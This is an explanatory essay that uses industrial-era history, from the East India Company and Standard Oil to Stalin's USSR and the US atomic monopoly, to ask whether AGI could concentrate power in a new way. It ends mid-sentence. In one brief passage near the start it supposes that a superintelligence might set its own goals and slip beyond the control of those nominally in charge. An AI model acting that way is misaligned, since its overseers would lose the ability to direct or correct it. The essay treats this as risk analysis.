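# Would Artificial General Intelligence Concentrate Power in a Way the Industrial Era Did Not?

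## What is being claimed, and what would count as a new kind of power?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some writers argue that a government, company or handful of people that controlled AGI could hold a kind of power that no ruler of the nineteenth or twentieth century had. Others answer that railways, telegraphs, monopolies and police states already did most of what these writers fear, and that AGI would only do it faster. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about whether "new" means larger or different in kind. People on both sides switch between these meanings.

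### What AGI is

Definitions of AGI vary, and some of the differences are relevant to power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AGI, treats it as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications. One concept, common in surveys of experts, is a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. A stricter one, measured against specialists in each field, is AI that could automate almost all the intellectual work that people can do remotely.

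*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on psychology, defining AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed, weights each at 10%, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

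Hendrycks and colleagues say that their scale measures human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a system could get a perfect score and still lack the specialised know-how of a tax inspector or a staff officer. A ruler needs that kind of work done, which is the reason to define AGI by the work it can do when the subject is power. This definition covers only intellectual work, though, and arresting people and fighting wars also take bodies, human or robotic.

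Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, is a further step. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that such a system might set its own goals, in which case the person nominally in charge might not hold the power.

The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are agents that carry out long tasks autonomously, either alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, is still a prediction.

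### Power and its two dimensions

Definitions of power usually start from the one the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in 1957, which Noël (2019) quotes in *What is Digital Power?* Under this definition, one party has power over another to the extent that it can make the other act in a way it would not have chosen on its own. Noël contrasts this with the older practice of adding up a state's territory, population, wealth and weapons. That sum measures only potential power. The Soviet Union had many of these assets and still collapsed without a fight. Measuring power over AI by counting chips and data centres calls for the same caution.

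Power is concentrated when a few people make the decisions that shape many lives and others can do little to stop them. The board of a central bank meets the first condition but not the second, because a parliament can rewrite the law under which the board works.

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power, and the distinction matters in this debate. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann's example of despotic power without infrastructural power is Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have her wish, provided that the person is at hand. Chinese and Roman emperors had nearly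 unlimited despotic power but had trouble reaching a subject who was out of sight. Modern democracies have the reverse combination. Their leaders cannot behead anyone on a whim, yet the state can tax incomes at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and can enforce its will almost anywhere in its territory within the day.

Crossing the two dimensions gives Mann four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
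|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Egypt, Persia, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended towards this) |

Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, with an especially large push from industrialisation, while despotic power has risen and fallen in every epoch without a trend. On this account, technology has made states steadily better at carrying out decisions but has not determined who makes them.

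Mann thinks that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, both examples of his authoritarian type, "probably" gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for their despotic powers, and that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He hedges the claim, and the evidence is a single comparison. If he is right, ruling without consent limited what industrial-era despots could get their societies to do, and one way to put the question about AGI is to ask whether that limit would remain.

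Infrastructure can also serve both the state and people who challenge it, as a road can carry both troops and petitioners. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on these concepts, describes how infrastructural power can become a means to despotic ends, above all in wartime, while also giving firms and citizens' groups ways to contest the state's projects.

### The claim that digital power is new

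The best-known argument that digital technology marks a break with the industrial past comes from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. In January 2016 he announced a "Fourth Industrial Revolution". In his account, the first revolution brought steam and railways, the second electricity and the assembly line, and the third computers. He said the fourth would be unlike anything people had experienced before because it was advancing exponentially, where earlier change had been linear, combined more technologies more deeply, and affected the whole of society and the world economy. He also expected it to fuse technologies across the physical, digital and biological worlds, so that advances in fields such as AI, robotics, biotechnology and new materials would build on and amplify one another.

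Schwab was describing change in general, so his terms need translating into claims about power. Velocity becomes speed, or how soon a decision takes effect. Scope becomes scale, the number of people and machines a decision can reach. Systems impact becomes systemic reach, or how many sides of life (work, money, news, policing) one controller can touch through the same system. Fusion becomes synchronisation, which means many technologies, or many copies of one system, advancing or acting together. Speed, scale and systemic reach fit easily under Mann's infrastructural power. Synchronisation fits less well, because a ruler whose instruments all act together may have less need to negotiate with the people who used to operate them.

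Another claim of novelty concerns who holds the power. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal letter on AI, Leo XIV (2026) argues that states largely guided innovation in the past, but that its main drivers today are private companies, often transnational, with more resources than many governments. He concludes that technological power has taken on an "unprecedented, predominantly 'private' aspect". In many cases, he argues, these companies rather than states control the platforms, data and computing power, and so set the terms of access for everyone else.

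The present-day half of Leo XIV's point is hard to dispute, but the historical half is shakier. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010), a history of communications in British India, describes how a trading company, the East India Company, ruled the territory until the mid-nineteenth century. Another private firm laid the telegraph cable that connected India to London in 1870, and by the early twentieth century the news agency Reuters controlled the news of the British Empire and most of Asia. These firms did rely on the state. Reuters took a government subsidy, and by 1860 the shipping lines were receiving almost a million pounds a year in mail contracts. So private control of a vital technology has plenty of precedent, and the stronger version of Leo XIV's point would be that some companies may no longer need the state's money or protection.

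Mann illustrated the limits of corporate power with General Motors, which controlled the assembly of cars and some of its employees' prospects but did not rule the territory around Detroit. A company that owned AGI might not have the same limits, because one system could in principle do the work of a car designer, a newspaper and a police department.

### The case for continuity

Schwab's critics replied that every industrial revolution looked like this. A 2016 critique in Slate traced the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" back to 1940, when Albert Carr used it to describe modern communications. Other writers announced a fourth industrial revolution again for atomic energy in 1948, electronics in 1955, computers in the 1970s and information technology in 1984. This record is a good reason to distrust such announcements, but it is weaker evidence about whether the revolution itself is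 happening, since a real one could follow several premature announcements.

The critique's point about exponential growth is better. Anything that grows by a constant fraction r each year grows exponentially, so a quantity x reaches x(1 + r)^t after t years. At 5% a year it doubles in about fourteen years, and at 50% in about twenty months, but the two curves differ only in r. Calling a change exponential therefore doesn't establish whether it differs in kind from the spread of the spinning jenny.

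The fusion of technologies has precedents too. Moll, in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, points out that the first industrial revolution depended on a transatlantic combination of cotton gins, spinning machines, mechanical looms and James Watt's steam engine. The factories of the second deliberately combined technologies on the assembly line, and the internet joined technologies together in the third. In *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Moll (2022) discusses an objection from Jeremy Rifkin, a writer on the future of work, that falling costs and digital technology's networked character had been changing velocity, scope and systems impact for some thirty years before Schwab presented these changes as a new revolution.

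Moll also uses a stricter standard for what counts as a "revolution". The first industrial revolution remade work, class and world trade, and the inventions were only part of it. The merchants who had organised spinning and weaving in workers' cottages then abandoned the cottages and built the factories. This history is useful for a question about power because it draws attention to who owned what before the machines arrived.

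Part of the reply is now hard to defend. Moll concluded that AI and machine learning were outgrowths of the computer age with no ground-breaking invention among them, but he wrote before the systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. The reply's structural argument still holds. Speed, scale, reach and combination marked every earlier revolution, so their presence in this one proves little. The Slate critique allowed one possible exception, that this time white-collar jobs were at risk as well as manual ones. It mentioned this almost in passing, but it matters here because AGI would do intellectual work, and officials, planners and censors are white-collar workers.

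### The telegraph

A large enough difference of degree might still amount to a difference of kind. The telegraph is a good place to test that, because it produced one of the largest jumps in speed on record and historians know what followed. Headrick gives the times that a message took to travel one way between Britain and India:

| Period | Means | Time one way |
|---|---|---|
| Until the 1830s | Sailing ship around Africa | 4 to 6 months |
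| 1850s | Steamers, with a land crossing of Egypt | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Late 1860s | Telegraph through the Ottoman Empire | about 6 days |
| Late 1860s | Telegraph through Russia and Persia | about 17 days |
| From 1870 | Submarine cable | 6 hours |
| By 1900 | Submarine cable | 1 to 2 hours |

The cable impressed contemporaries. The Spectator reported in June 1870 that, at the cable's opening, a message from Simla, India, reached Washington in 40 minutes. The Prince of Wales also telegraphed the Viceroy of India.

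Whether steam or the telegraph brought the greater change depends on whether one compares speeds or counts days saved. The cable of 1870 was roughly 500 to 700 times faster than the sailing ship, 110 to 170 times faster than the steamer, and about 25 times faster than the better of the two overland lines. But steamers had already taken three months or more off the sailing time, so the cable could save at most the four to six weeks that remained. Kaukiainen (2001), in *Shrinking the world*, found the same pattern around the globe: dispatch times fell to about a third between 1820 and 1860, before the long-distance telegraph, and on most routes this saved more days than the telegraph did afterwards.

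The telegraph differed in kind from earlier means of communication, though the table does not show this. Wenzlhuemer (2007), in *The Development of Telegraphy, 1870–1900*, locates the difference in the separation of communication from transport. Beacons and drums had long carried signals agreed in advance, but any more complex message had to travel with a person, a horse or a ship and could go no faster than they did. The telegraph removed that limit, and would have done so even if the early lines had been ten times slower, provided they were still faster than the mail.

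The telegraph had mixed effects on British power in India. The British used their first lines to help crush the Indian rebellion of 1857, and a correspondent of *The Times* wrote that without them the commander-in-chief would lose the effect of half his force. After 1870 London could send an order to Bombay and get an answer within a day. The Persians and Romans had reserved their courier systems for official messages, but the cables cost too much for that, so the companies opened them to paying customers. Indian nationalists also used the telegraph, printed newspapers and travelled by rail. In 1908 the telegraph workers went on strike, spread the strike by telegraph, and won concessions for some of the workers. The government passed a series of press laws, but it had too few staff to read every newspaper, and most of those staff were Indians who sympathised with the nationalists.

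Headrick concludes that the communications network undermined the empire that built it. That is a strong claim to rest on one colony, and two world wars also contributed to the outcome. But the case does establish that even after messages became several hundred times faster, the British in India still depended on clerks, signallers and censors who could refuse their orders.

### A test of novelty

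Larger numbers cannot show whether a form of power is new in kind, but the example of the telegraph suggests a test that might. A form of power is new in kind if it removes a limit that restrained every ruler and firm of the industrial era, however strong. By this test, AGI could be enormously important without creating a new kind of power, if it only made familiar powers cheaper and quicker to use.

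Loosening a limit is different from removing it. A dictator who needs a tenth as many soldiers as before still has to worry about whether they will fire on a crowd, and may worry more than one who needs the full number, because each soldier now matters ten times as much. Only needing no soldiers at all removes that worry. In practice the line between loosening and removing will often be unclear, and several loosened limits might together have an effect that no single removal does. That is a fair objection to the test and a reason to track loosened limits as well as removed ones.

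These are limits on ruling, which is harder than destroying. Mann notes that armies have always been able to strike much further than governments could govern. His example is Britain's 1982 expedition to the Falkland Islands, which could defeat Argentina but could not give the islands a political future. Nuclear weapons greatly extended how far states could strike but did little to extend how far they could govern.

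Six limits seem to have held throughout the industrial era:

- Rulers and owners depended on people's work. They needed most adults to produce goods, pay taxes and serve in armies, and people whom a ruler needs can bargain by stopping, as the telegraph workers did.
- They needed obedient officials and soldiers. Every order passed through people who could refuse it, delay it or change sides.
- Knowledge was scattered. What a government would have to know in order to direct a society lay in millions of heads and papers, and it could never employ enough readers.
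- Rivals were close behind. Mann observes that states have never kept control of their own logistical inventions: writing served the temple bureaucracies of Mesopotamia first and traders and village priests later, and statistics passed from governments to corporations.
- Many hands are difficult to coordinate. In 1852 the governor-general of India, the Marquess of Dalhousie, complained to London that the sheer number of functionaries, boards and references slowed every large public measure, even when everybody involved was in favour of it.
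- Rulers died. Whatever loyalty or fear they had built up was partly personal, and a successor had to build it again.

These limits are connected. A government that could replace its clerks with machines would loosen at least three of them at once, because clerks do work, can disobey and have to be coordinated. A limit can also come back in another form. A ruler who no longer needs signallers may need the engineers who keep the data centres running, or a foreign supplier of chips, and either could make the demands the signallers made in 1908.

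## How concentrated did power become between 1800 and 2000, and what limited it?

Limits that held ordinary governments may not apply to more powerful actors, so the better test is whether they also held the strongest rulers and firms of the period. Five cases stand out: the East India Company, Britain at its industrial and imperial peak, Standard Oil, the Soviet state under Stalin, and the United States in the four years when it alone had the atomic bomb. Ranking the five would mean little because soldiers, barrels of oil and bombs can't be measured on a common scale, but it is easier to compare what stopped them.

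### The East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. It became a government in August 1765, when its troops had defeated the Mughal emperor Shah Alam and he gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Within a few months, 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers effectively ruled these rich provinces (Dalrymple, 2019, *The Anarchy*).

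Tax revenue is probably the best measure of what followed. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, puts it at £3 million in 1764, £8 million in 1800 and £21 million in 1853. Roy's figures for the provinces under direct Company rule in 1853 total about 120 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population. The size of the army is less certain. Roy gives a standing force of 153,000 in 1808, while Dalrymple gives around 200,000 in 1803, twice the size of the British army. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different dates and count different people as soldiers, but even the lowest is extraordinarily large for a company's army.

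Roy's explanation for the conquest is financial. Indian states paid their commanders with land and tax concessions, so each war left the treasury weaker. The Company held the fertile plain of the lower Ganges, where Bengal yielded about £52 in revenue per square mile in 1795, against £14 for Mysore in 1799. It also secured landlords' compliance by giving them a title they could sell. The revenue paid for a regular army, which took 81% of it in 1796–97. Roy doubts that better weapons explain the conquest, because Indian rulers also hired European officers and the Company's own soldiers were mostly Indian.

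Dalrymple puts more weight on support from London. Parliament lent the Company ships and soldiers, and nearly a quarter of the MPs who voted to treat the Indian tax rights as the Company's property, rather than the Crown's, owned Company stock. The two explanations are compatible, since Roy explains why the Company defeated its Indian rivals and Dalrymple explains why the British state was willing to let a private firm keep what it had won.

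That willingness ended when the Company needed money. By 1772 famine and plunder in Bengal had cut its revenue, and it had debts of £1.5 million and owed the Crown another £1 million in unpaid tax. The directors asked the Bank of England for a total of £700,000 and got £200,000. The government rescued the Company in 1773 and in return took the right to regulate it. From 1784 a government Board of Control supervised its political affairs, according to Qatar Digital Library's *Brief history English East India Company 1600–1858*. Parliament renewed its charter for only twenty years at a time and took away some of its trading rights at each renewal. According to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, the charter of 1813 asserted the Crown's sovereignty over all Company territory, and by 1833 the Company had lost its last monopoly, on the China tea trade.

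The East India Company had lost much of its independence by the time it was largest. In 1765 it ruled three provinces and answered to almost nobody but its shareholders. By 1856 it governed two thirds of the subcontinent, but it no longer traded, and it ruled under authority that Parliament had granted and could withdraw.

The Company's own soldiers brought its rule to an end. In 1857, most of the Indian troops in the Bengal Army, the largest of its three armies, mutinied. The mutiny is usually attributed to a rumour that new rifle cartridges, which soldiers had to bite open, were greased with cow and pig fat, offensive to Hindus and Muslims respectively. David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, argues that religion served largely as cover for complaints about the conditions of service, and that officers had lost touch with their men. If David is right, the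 soldiers' obedience depended partly on their terms of employment, which the Company had allowed to worsen.

Britain suppressed the revolt, but the Crown took over the Company's territory and army in 1858, and Parliament dissolved the firm in 1874. The new rulers trusted Indian soldiers less than the Company had. A commission proposed keeping 80,000 European troops beside 190,000 Indian ones, according to a speech in the UK Parliament's records. Before the mutiny, Indian soldiers had outnumbered Europeans by at least five to one. Better pay and closer attention to grievances also helped keep Indian soldiers loyal, and David finds no further serious disaffection until the Second World War. A government could therefore manage its dependence on soldiers, but only by continuing to spend money on them.

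### Britain's industrial lead and its empire

Economic historians agree that Britain led the world in manufacturing for much of the nineteenth century, but their estimates of its lead differ considerably. The most widely used figures are Paul Bairoch's. In the version printed in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880. An older League of Nations estimate, reproduced in Fordham University's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*, puts Britain's share at 31.8% in 1870.

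| Share of world manufacturing (%) | Bairoch, 1880 | Bairoch, 1900 | League of Nations, 1870 | League of Nations, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9 | 18.5 | 31.8 | 14.0 |
| United States | 14.7 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 35.8 |
| Germany | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 15.7 |

Much of the gap between the League's and Bairoch's figures seems to come from Asia. The League's table leaves only 11% of world production in 1870 for all countries outside North America and Europe's main producers. Bairoch gave China and South Asia alone 28.3% in 1860 and 15.3% in 1880. The two sources most likely differ because Bairoch counted goods made by hand in homes and workshops, while the League mostly counted factory output. The League's higher figure for Britain may be more useful for judging who could equip a modern navy, but Bairoch's is better for measuring Britain's share of all the world's cloth and tools.

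The decline is not in dispute, and coal and iron output also shows it. Both are measured in tonnes, which avoids the problem of valuing handmade goods. In the late 1870s Britain smelted 6.5 million tonnes of pig iron a year to Germany's 1.8 million. Soon after 1900 it smelted 8.8 million to Germany's 7.9 million. Britain's lead in output per head lasted longer, but the United States had passed it by 1913. On Bairoch's index, where Britain in 1900 equals 100, Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* gives Britain 87 and the United States 38 in 1880, and 115 and 126 in 1913. The textbook fairly calls these data "far from perfect", but only very large errors could reverse a change of that size.

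Britain had tried to keep its head start by barring skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843, but neither rule worked well. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 having memorised the designs. British investors later put large sums into American railways, which helped build the American economy that overtook Britain's. Poorer countries took longer to follow, and Bénétrix dates the general catch-up of less industrialised countries to 1920–1990.

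A country's share of world manufacturing is also weak evidence of how few people held power. Thousands of separate firms produced Britain's 23%, and no minister could tell them what to produce or whom to supply. British governments could draw on the industrial lead mostly by taxing and borrowing, so it gave them an advantage more than it concentrated power.

The empire was more directly a form of rule than the industrial share was, and it peaked about forty years later. History Skills' *What was the real size of the British Empire at its peak?* gives its area in 1920 as 35.5 million square kilometres, about 24% of the world's land. Royal Museums Greenwich's *The size of the British Empire* accepts the popular figure of a quarter only if it includes protectorates, which were under formal British protection but not strictly part of the empire. The date of the peak is also uncertain. Royal Museums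 Greenwich chooses 1919, noting that Ireland and Egypt became independent three years later. A BBC History Magazine article on Magzter dates the peak to September 1923, when Britain's mandate over Palestine took effect and the king had some 460 million subjects.

Much of this territory already ran its own affairs. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa had their own parliaments, and the British government could not simply order them to send troops or raise taxes. In 1922 Britain also accepted a treaty that allowed the United States a battle fleet as large as its own. Britain then had the largest empire in history, but it made perhaps a seventh of the world's manufactures and could no longer afford to outbuild its main naval rival.

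### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil came closer than any other industrial company to controlling a whole national industry. He founded it in Cleveland in 1870, and in about six weeks in early 1872 it bought 22 of its 26 competitors there. By 1880 it refined about 90% of American oil.

Standard Oil's size helped it grow further. Railways wanted large, regular shipments and gave Standard secret discounts, which let it undersell rivals and then buy them. It also added pipelines, so competitors had to ship their oil through a system it controlled. Economists still disagree about how much of its success came from these tactics and how much from lower costs. Kerosene became much cheaper while Standard dominated the trade, which supports the case for efficiency. But low prices do not show that Standard lacked power over its rivals, because a refiner whom the railways charged double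 had little choice but to sell his business to Standard.

Estimates of Rockefeller's fortune in 1913 reach about $900 million, or 2.3% of that year's US GDP of some $39 billion. The comparison is rough because a fortune is a stock of assets and GDP is a yearly flow. The percentage also depends on the date. A common estimate of his fortune at his death in 1937 is $1.4 billion, or 1.5% of that year's GDP. Claims that he was worth several hundred billion of today's dollars apply such percentages to the modern economy, while adjusting only for prices gives a far smaller sum.

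Competitors had begun to take market share from Standard before the government broke it up. The Texas oil strike of 1901 opened fields that Standard did not control, and new firms such as Gulf and Texaco grew there. Abroad, Standard competed with Russian oil producers and then Royal Dutch Shell. Its share of American refining had fallen to about 65% by 1911. That year the Supreme Court found that it had broken the antitrust law of 1890 and ordered it split into 34 companies.

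Standard Oil complied with the court's order to break up. It had lawyers and friendly senators, but no soldiers or tax collectors, and its property rights depended on the courts that enforced them. The break-up ended one management's control of an industry, but it made Rockefeller richer, because he held shares in all the successor companies and their prices rose. The case is therefore a good example of a state overruling a private company, but not of a state reducing private wealth.

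### The Soviet state under Stalin

Joseph Stalin's government had more control over its population than any of the other four powers did. In 1928 private peasants grew nearly all the country's food. By 1937 about 93% of peasant households belonged to collective farms, and according to official statistics, the state and the collective farms produced over 99% of national income. The state was the main employer, landlord and retailer, and ran the courts and newspapers.

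The Soviet state also controlled movement. From 1932 townspeople needed an internal passport and a residence permit. Most collective farmers got no passport, so they could not legally move to a city without permission. A decree of June 1940 made it a crime to quit a job without permission or to arrive more than twenty minutes late. In the early 1950s the labour camps and colonies held about 2.5 million people.

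The Soviet government collectivized farming mainly through violence, but it sometimes had to give way. In the winter of 1929–30 officials forced more than half of peasant households into collectives. Peasants rioted and slaughtered their animals, and in March 1930 Stalin blamed local officials for excesses and let people leave. Within months the share of households in collectives fell below a quarter. The state then resumed the campaign and succeeded, but caused a famine that killed at least five million people in 1932 and 1933. The number of cattle and horses fell by nearly half between 1928 and 1933. Even then the state let each farm household keep a small private plot, and in the late 1930s these plots supplied most of the country's milk and meat.

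The 1940 labour decree met quieter resistance. Courts convicted around two million people in its first six months, mostly for absence or lateness. Managers who were short of workers hid offences, and the government had to threaten managers and judges with prosecution to make them enforce the law. This kind of evidence would support Mann's suspicion about the drawbacks of ruling without consent. Planners also depended on reports that managers had good reasons to falsify.

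Stalin responded to unreliable officials with terror. The secret police recorded nearly 700,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, and the victims included three of the army's five marshals. Two successive heads of the secret police were also shot. The terror kept subordinates afraid, but it removed experienced commanders shortly before a war, and Stalin still depended on other people to carry out the arrests.

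The harshest form of Stalin's system ended soon after he died on 5 March 1953. Within three weeks his successors announced an amnesty that released more than a million prisoners, and by the end of the year they had executed Lavrenty Beria, the most feared of his police chiefs. In 1956 they repealed the criminal penalties for leaving a job, and Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin to a closed party congress. The one-party state lasted until 1991, but Stalin's successors had personal reasons to dismantle the terror because they had feared arrest themselves.

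Stalin had almost total control at home, but Soviet power was much less exceptional abroad. Angus Maddison, an economist who reconstructed national incomes over many centuries, estimated that the Soviet Union produced just under 10% of world output in 1950. Its economy was about a third the size of the American one.

### The United States, 1945 to 1949

The United States produced 27% of the world's output in 1950, by Maddison's estimate, and about 45% of the world's manufacturing output in 1953, by Bairoch's. Both shares were very high for a country with about 6% of the world's people, partly because the war had wrecked the other industrial powers and left American factories untouched. The common claim that the country produced half the world's output in 1945 fits manufacturing better than the whole economy, and world totals for that year are guesswork because Germany and Japan were in ruins.

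The atomic bomb was a different kind of advantage because at first only one country had it. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In principle, the United States could have used its monopoly to forbid other countries to build a bomb and to enforce the ban, but it could not even get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin, where American troops were stationed.

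One reason is that there were few bombs. Declassified figures show 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. None was kept ready for use, and a team of about 39 people needed two days to assemble one. With a few dozen such weapons, the United States could have killed an enormous number of people but not occupied the Soviet Union.

Occupying territory required soldiers, and the soldiers wanted to go home. In January 1946, troops in Manila and elsewhere demonstrated against the slow pace of discharge. Their families wrote to Congress, whose members faced an election that autumn. Mass armies had helped ordinary men win the vote in many countries, and American voters used their influence to press for a smaller army. American forces shrank from about 12 million in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947.

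The American monopoly on the atomic bomb depended on many people keeping a secret. At its peak, the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, employed 130,000 people. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis of AI and power by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, cites this number to show how many people large undertakings have needed. One of the project's scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design to Soviet intelligence. American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, about four years after the first Soviet test actually took place. Soviet physicists could probably have built a bomb without Fuchs, since the hardest thing to learn was that one would work, and everyone knew that after Hiroshima.

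The United States chose some of the limits on its power after 1945. Congress put atomic weapons under a civilian commission, and from 1948 the Marshall Plan spent about $13 billion on rebuilding Western Europe, including countries that would soon compete with American industry. Washington wanted allies and customers more than it wanted to keep its share of world output. A different government might have used the four-year American nuclear monopoly to seek more power, though it is hard to know how much it would have gained.

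### Compared with today

Power is more dispersed now on most of these measures. 80,000 Hours says that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1%. The figure for countries is slightly too low at market exchange rates, which put the United States at about 26%. Adjusted for local prices, the American share is about 15% and China's is just under 20%. Maddison's figure of 27% for the American share in 1950 uses the same kind of adjustment, so that share has fallen by nearly half. Manufacturing is the exception, because China now accounts for somewhat more than a quarter of it, which is above Britain's peak in Bairoch's series.

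For companies, 80,000 Hours uses Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion equals about 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. Walmart's actual share is much smaller, because GDP counts only the value a firm adds and most of Walmart's revenue goes to suppliers. The East India Company, by Dalrymple's account, generated close to half of Britain's trade, and it had an army of 200,000. No company today has a comparable army or comparable weight in a major economy.

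Individual fortunes have kept pace with the economy better. In 2025 the three richest men together had about $1 trillion, or around 3% of US GDP, although fortunes held in shares can change quickly. Rockefeller's fortune alone had reached 2.3%. None of these men could conscript anyone, and a court could still order any of them to sell a company.

The six limits do not include that last restraint. Both private firms among the five cases lost their power to a higher authority, the state, which they could not resist by force. A government has no such authority above it, which may be why Stalin's rule ended only with his death. In the United States, elections and legislatures partly restrained the government, but they depended on officials and soldiers accepting the results.

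| Case | Which of the six limits held it | Other restraints |
|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Need for obedient soldiers: most of the Bengal Army's Indian troops mutinied | Parliament's loans, charters and takeover |
| Britain's industry and empire | Rivals close behind: the United States and Germany caught up. Difficulty of coordination: separate firms and self-governing dominions | Cost of the navy |
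| Standard Oil | Rivals close behind: new oil fields and foreign producers | The Supreme Court |
| Soviet state under Stalin | Dependence on work: peasants and absent workers. Need for obedient officials. Scattered knowledge: false reports to planners. Death of the ruler. Rivals close behind: a larger American economy | None at home with power over Stalin |
| United States, 1945–49 | Dependence on military service: troops and voters demanded demobilisation. Rivals close behind: the Soviet bomb | Elections, Congress and a choice to rebuild allies |

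## Would governments still depend on their citizens' work, taxes and military service?

Most governments of the industrial era needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and fight. Many scholars think this need helped ordinary people win the vote, free schooling and pensions. If they are right, and AI comes to do most of the work, people could lose the bargaining power behind those gains even if nobody tries to take it.

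Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because neither could run without them. States had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed willing soldiers. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), similarly argue that when states replaced mercenaries with conscripts from the late eighteenth century, elites began to provide public goods and take less for themselves so that the population would put up with war.

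Needing people's help is different from fearing them, though, and much of the historical evidence is about fear.

### The threat of revolution

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich elites gave the vote to poor people, who would then tax them, because they feared a revolution and could not prevent one with promises.

In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority that can revolt only in occasional years. Let q be the chance that the poor can revolt in any given year, and T the most that the rich can transfer to each poor person in a year. If the rich keep power and promise to share, the poor get T now but can expect an average of only qT in each later year, because the rich pay only in years when the poor can revolt. If the poor have the vote, they get T every year. When q is small, the promise is worth too little to prevent a revolt,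 so the rich have to give the poor the vote. When q is close to 1, the promise is believable because the poor will soon be able to revolt again.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that a well-organised working class is less likely to get the vote. They think this fits Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and got a welfare state decades before it became a real parliamentary democracy in 1919.

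Britain is their most detailed case. Riots came before the Reform Acts of 1832 and 1867, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The 1832 act raised the electorate to 813,000, the 1867 act raised it from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and the 1884 act doubled it. Spending on ordinary people followed. About 40% of ten-year-olds were in school in 1870, and all of them were by 1900. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War must account for some of that.

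Other studies mostly support the importance of pressure from below. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found that revolutionary events in neighbouring countries made European governments more likely to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, concluded from worldwide data that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it. Lizzeri and Persico offer the main dissent in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, arguing that a majority of the elite could want a wider electorate without any threat, because it would push politicians towards useful public programmes.

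None of this directly tests whether governments shared power because they needed workers. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor matter because they can seize the country's capital, and they would matter just as much if the rich had no use for their labour. If the model is right, AI that replaced workers would not remove the reason to share power unless the government also stopped fearing revolt. That would depend on whether machines could replace soldiers and police.

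### Railways and mass armies

Military service is a clearer case of governments needing their citizens. Technology first created that need and then reduced it. Before railways, no state could keep an army of millions in the field, because soldiers had to live largely off the surrounding land. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and compared 443 country-years of war.

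They found that wartime armies were on average about 2 million larger after 1859, the year France first made major use of railways in a war, and that the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. The average share had been below 2% in each of the three previous centuries. Each extra thousand kilometres of track went with roughly 44,000 more troops. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army, made no clear difference across the great powers.

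After 1970, when accurate cruise missiles began to let states strike from a distance, the share of the population in the military fell by about 2 percentage points, almost back to its level before railways. The finding is weaker for this period than for the railway era, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Leaving out both world wars also changes the results considerably.

Conscription helped men win the vote, but mainly in wartime, when they were most at risk of being killed. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote. Without conscription, the chance that a country would extend male suffrage in a given year was about 1.5%. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. The study found no link between conscription and wider moves to democracy, and conscript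 armies were no less likely than professional ones to overthrow elected governments.

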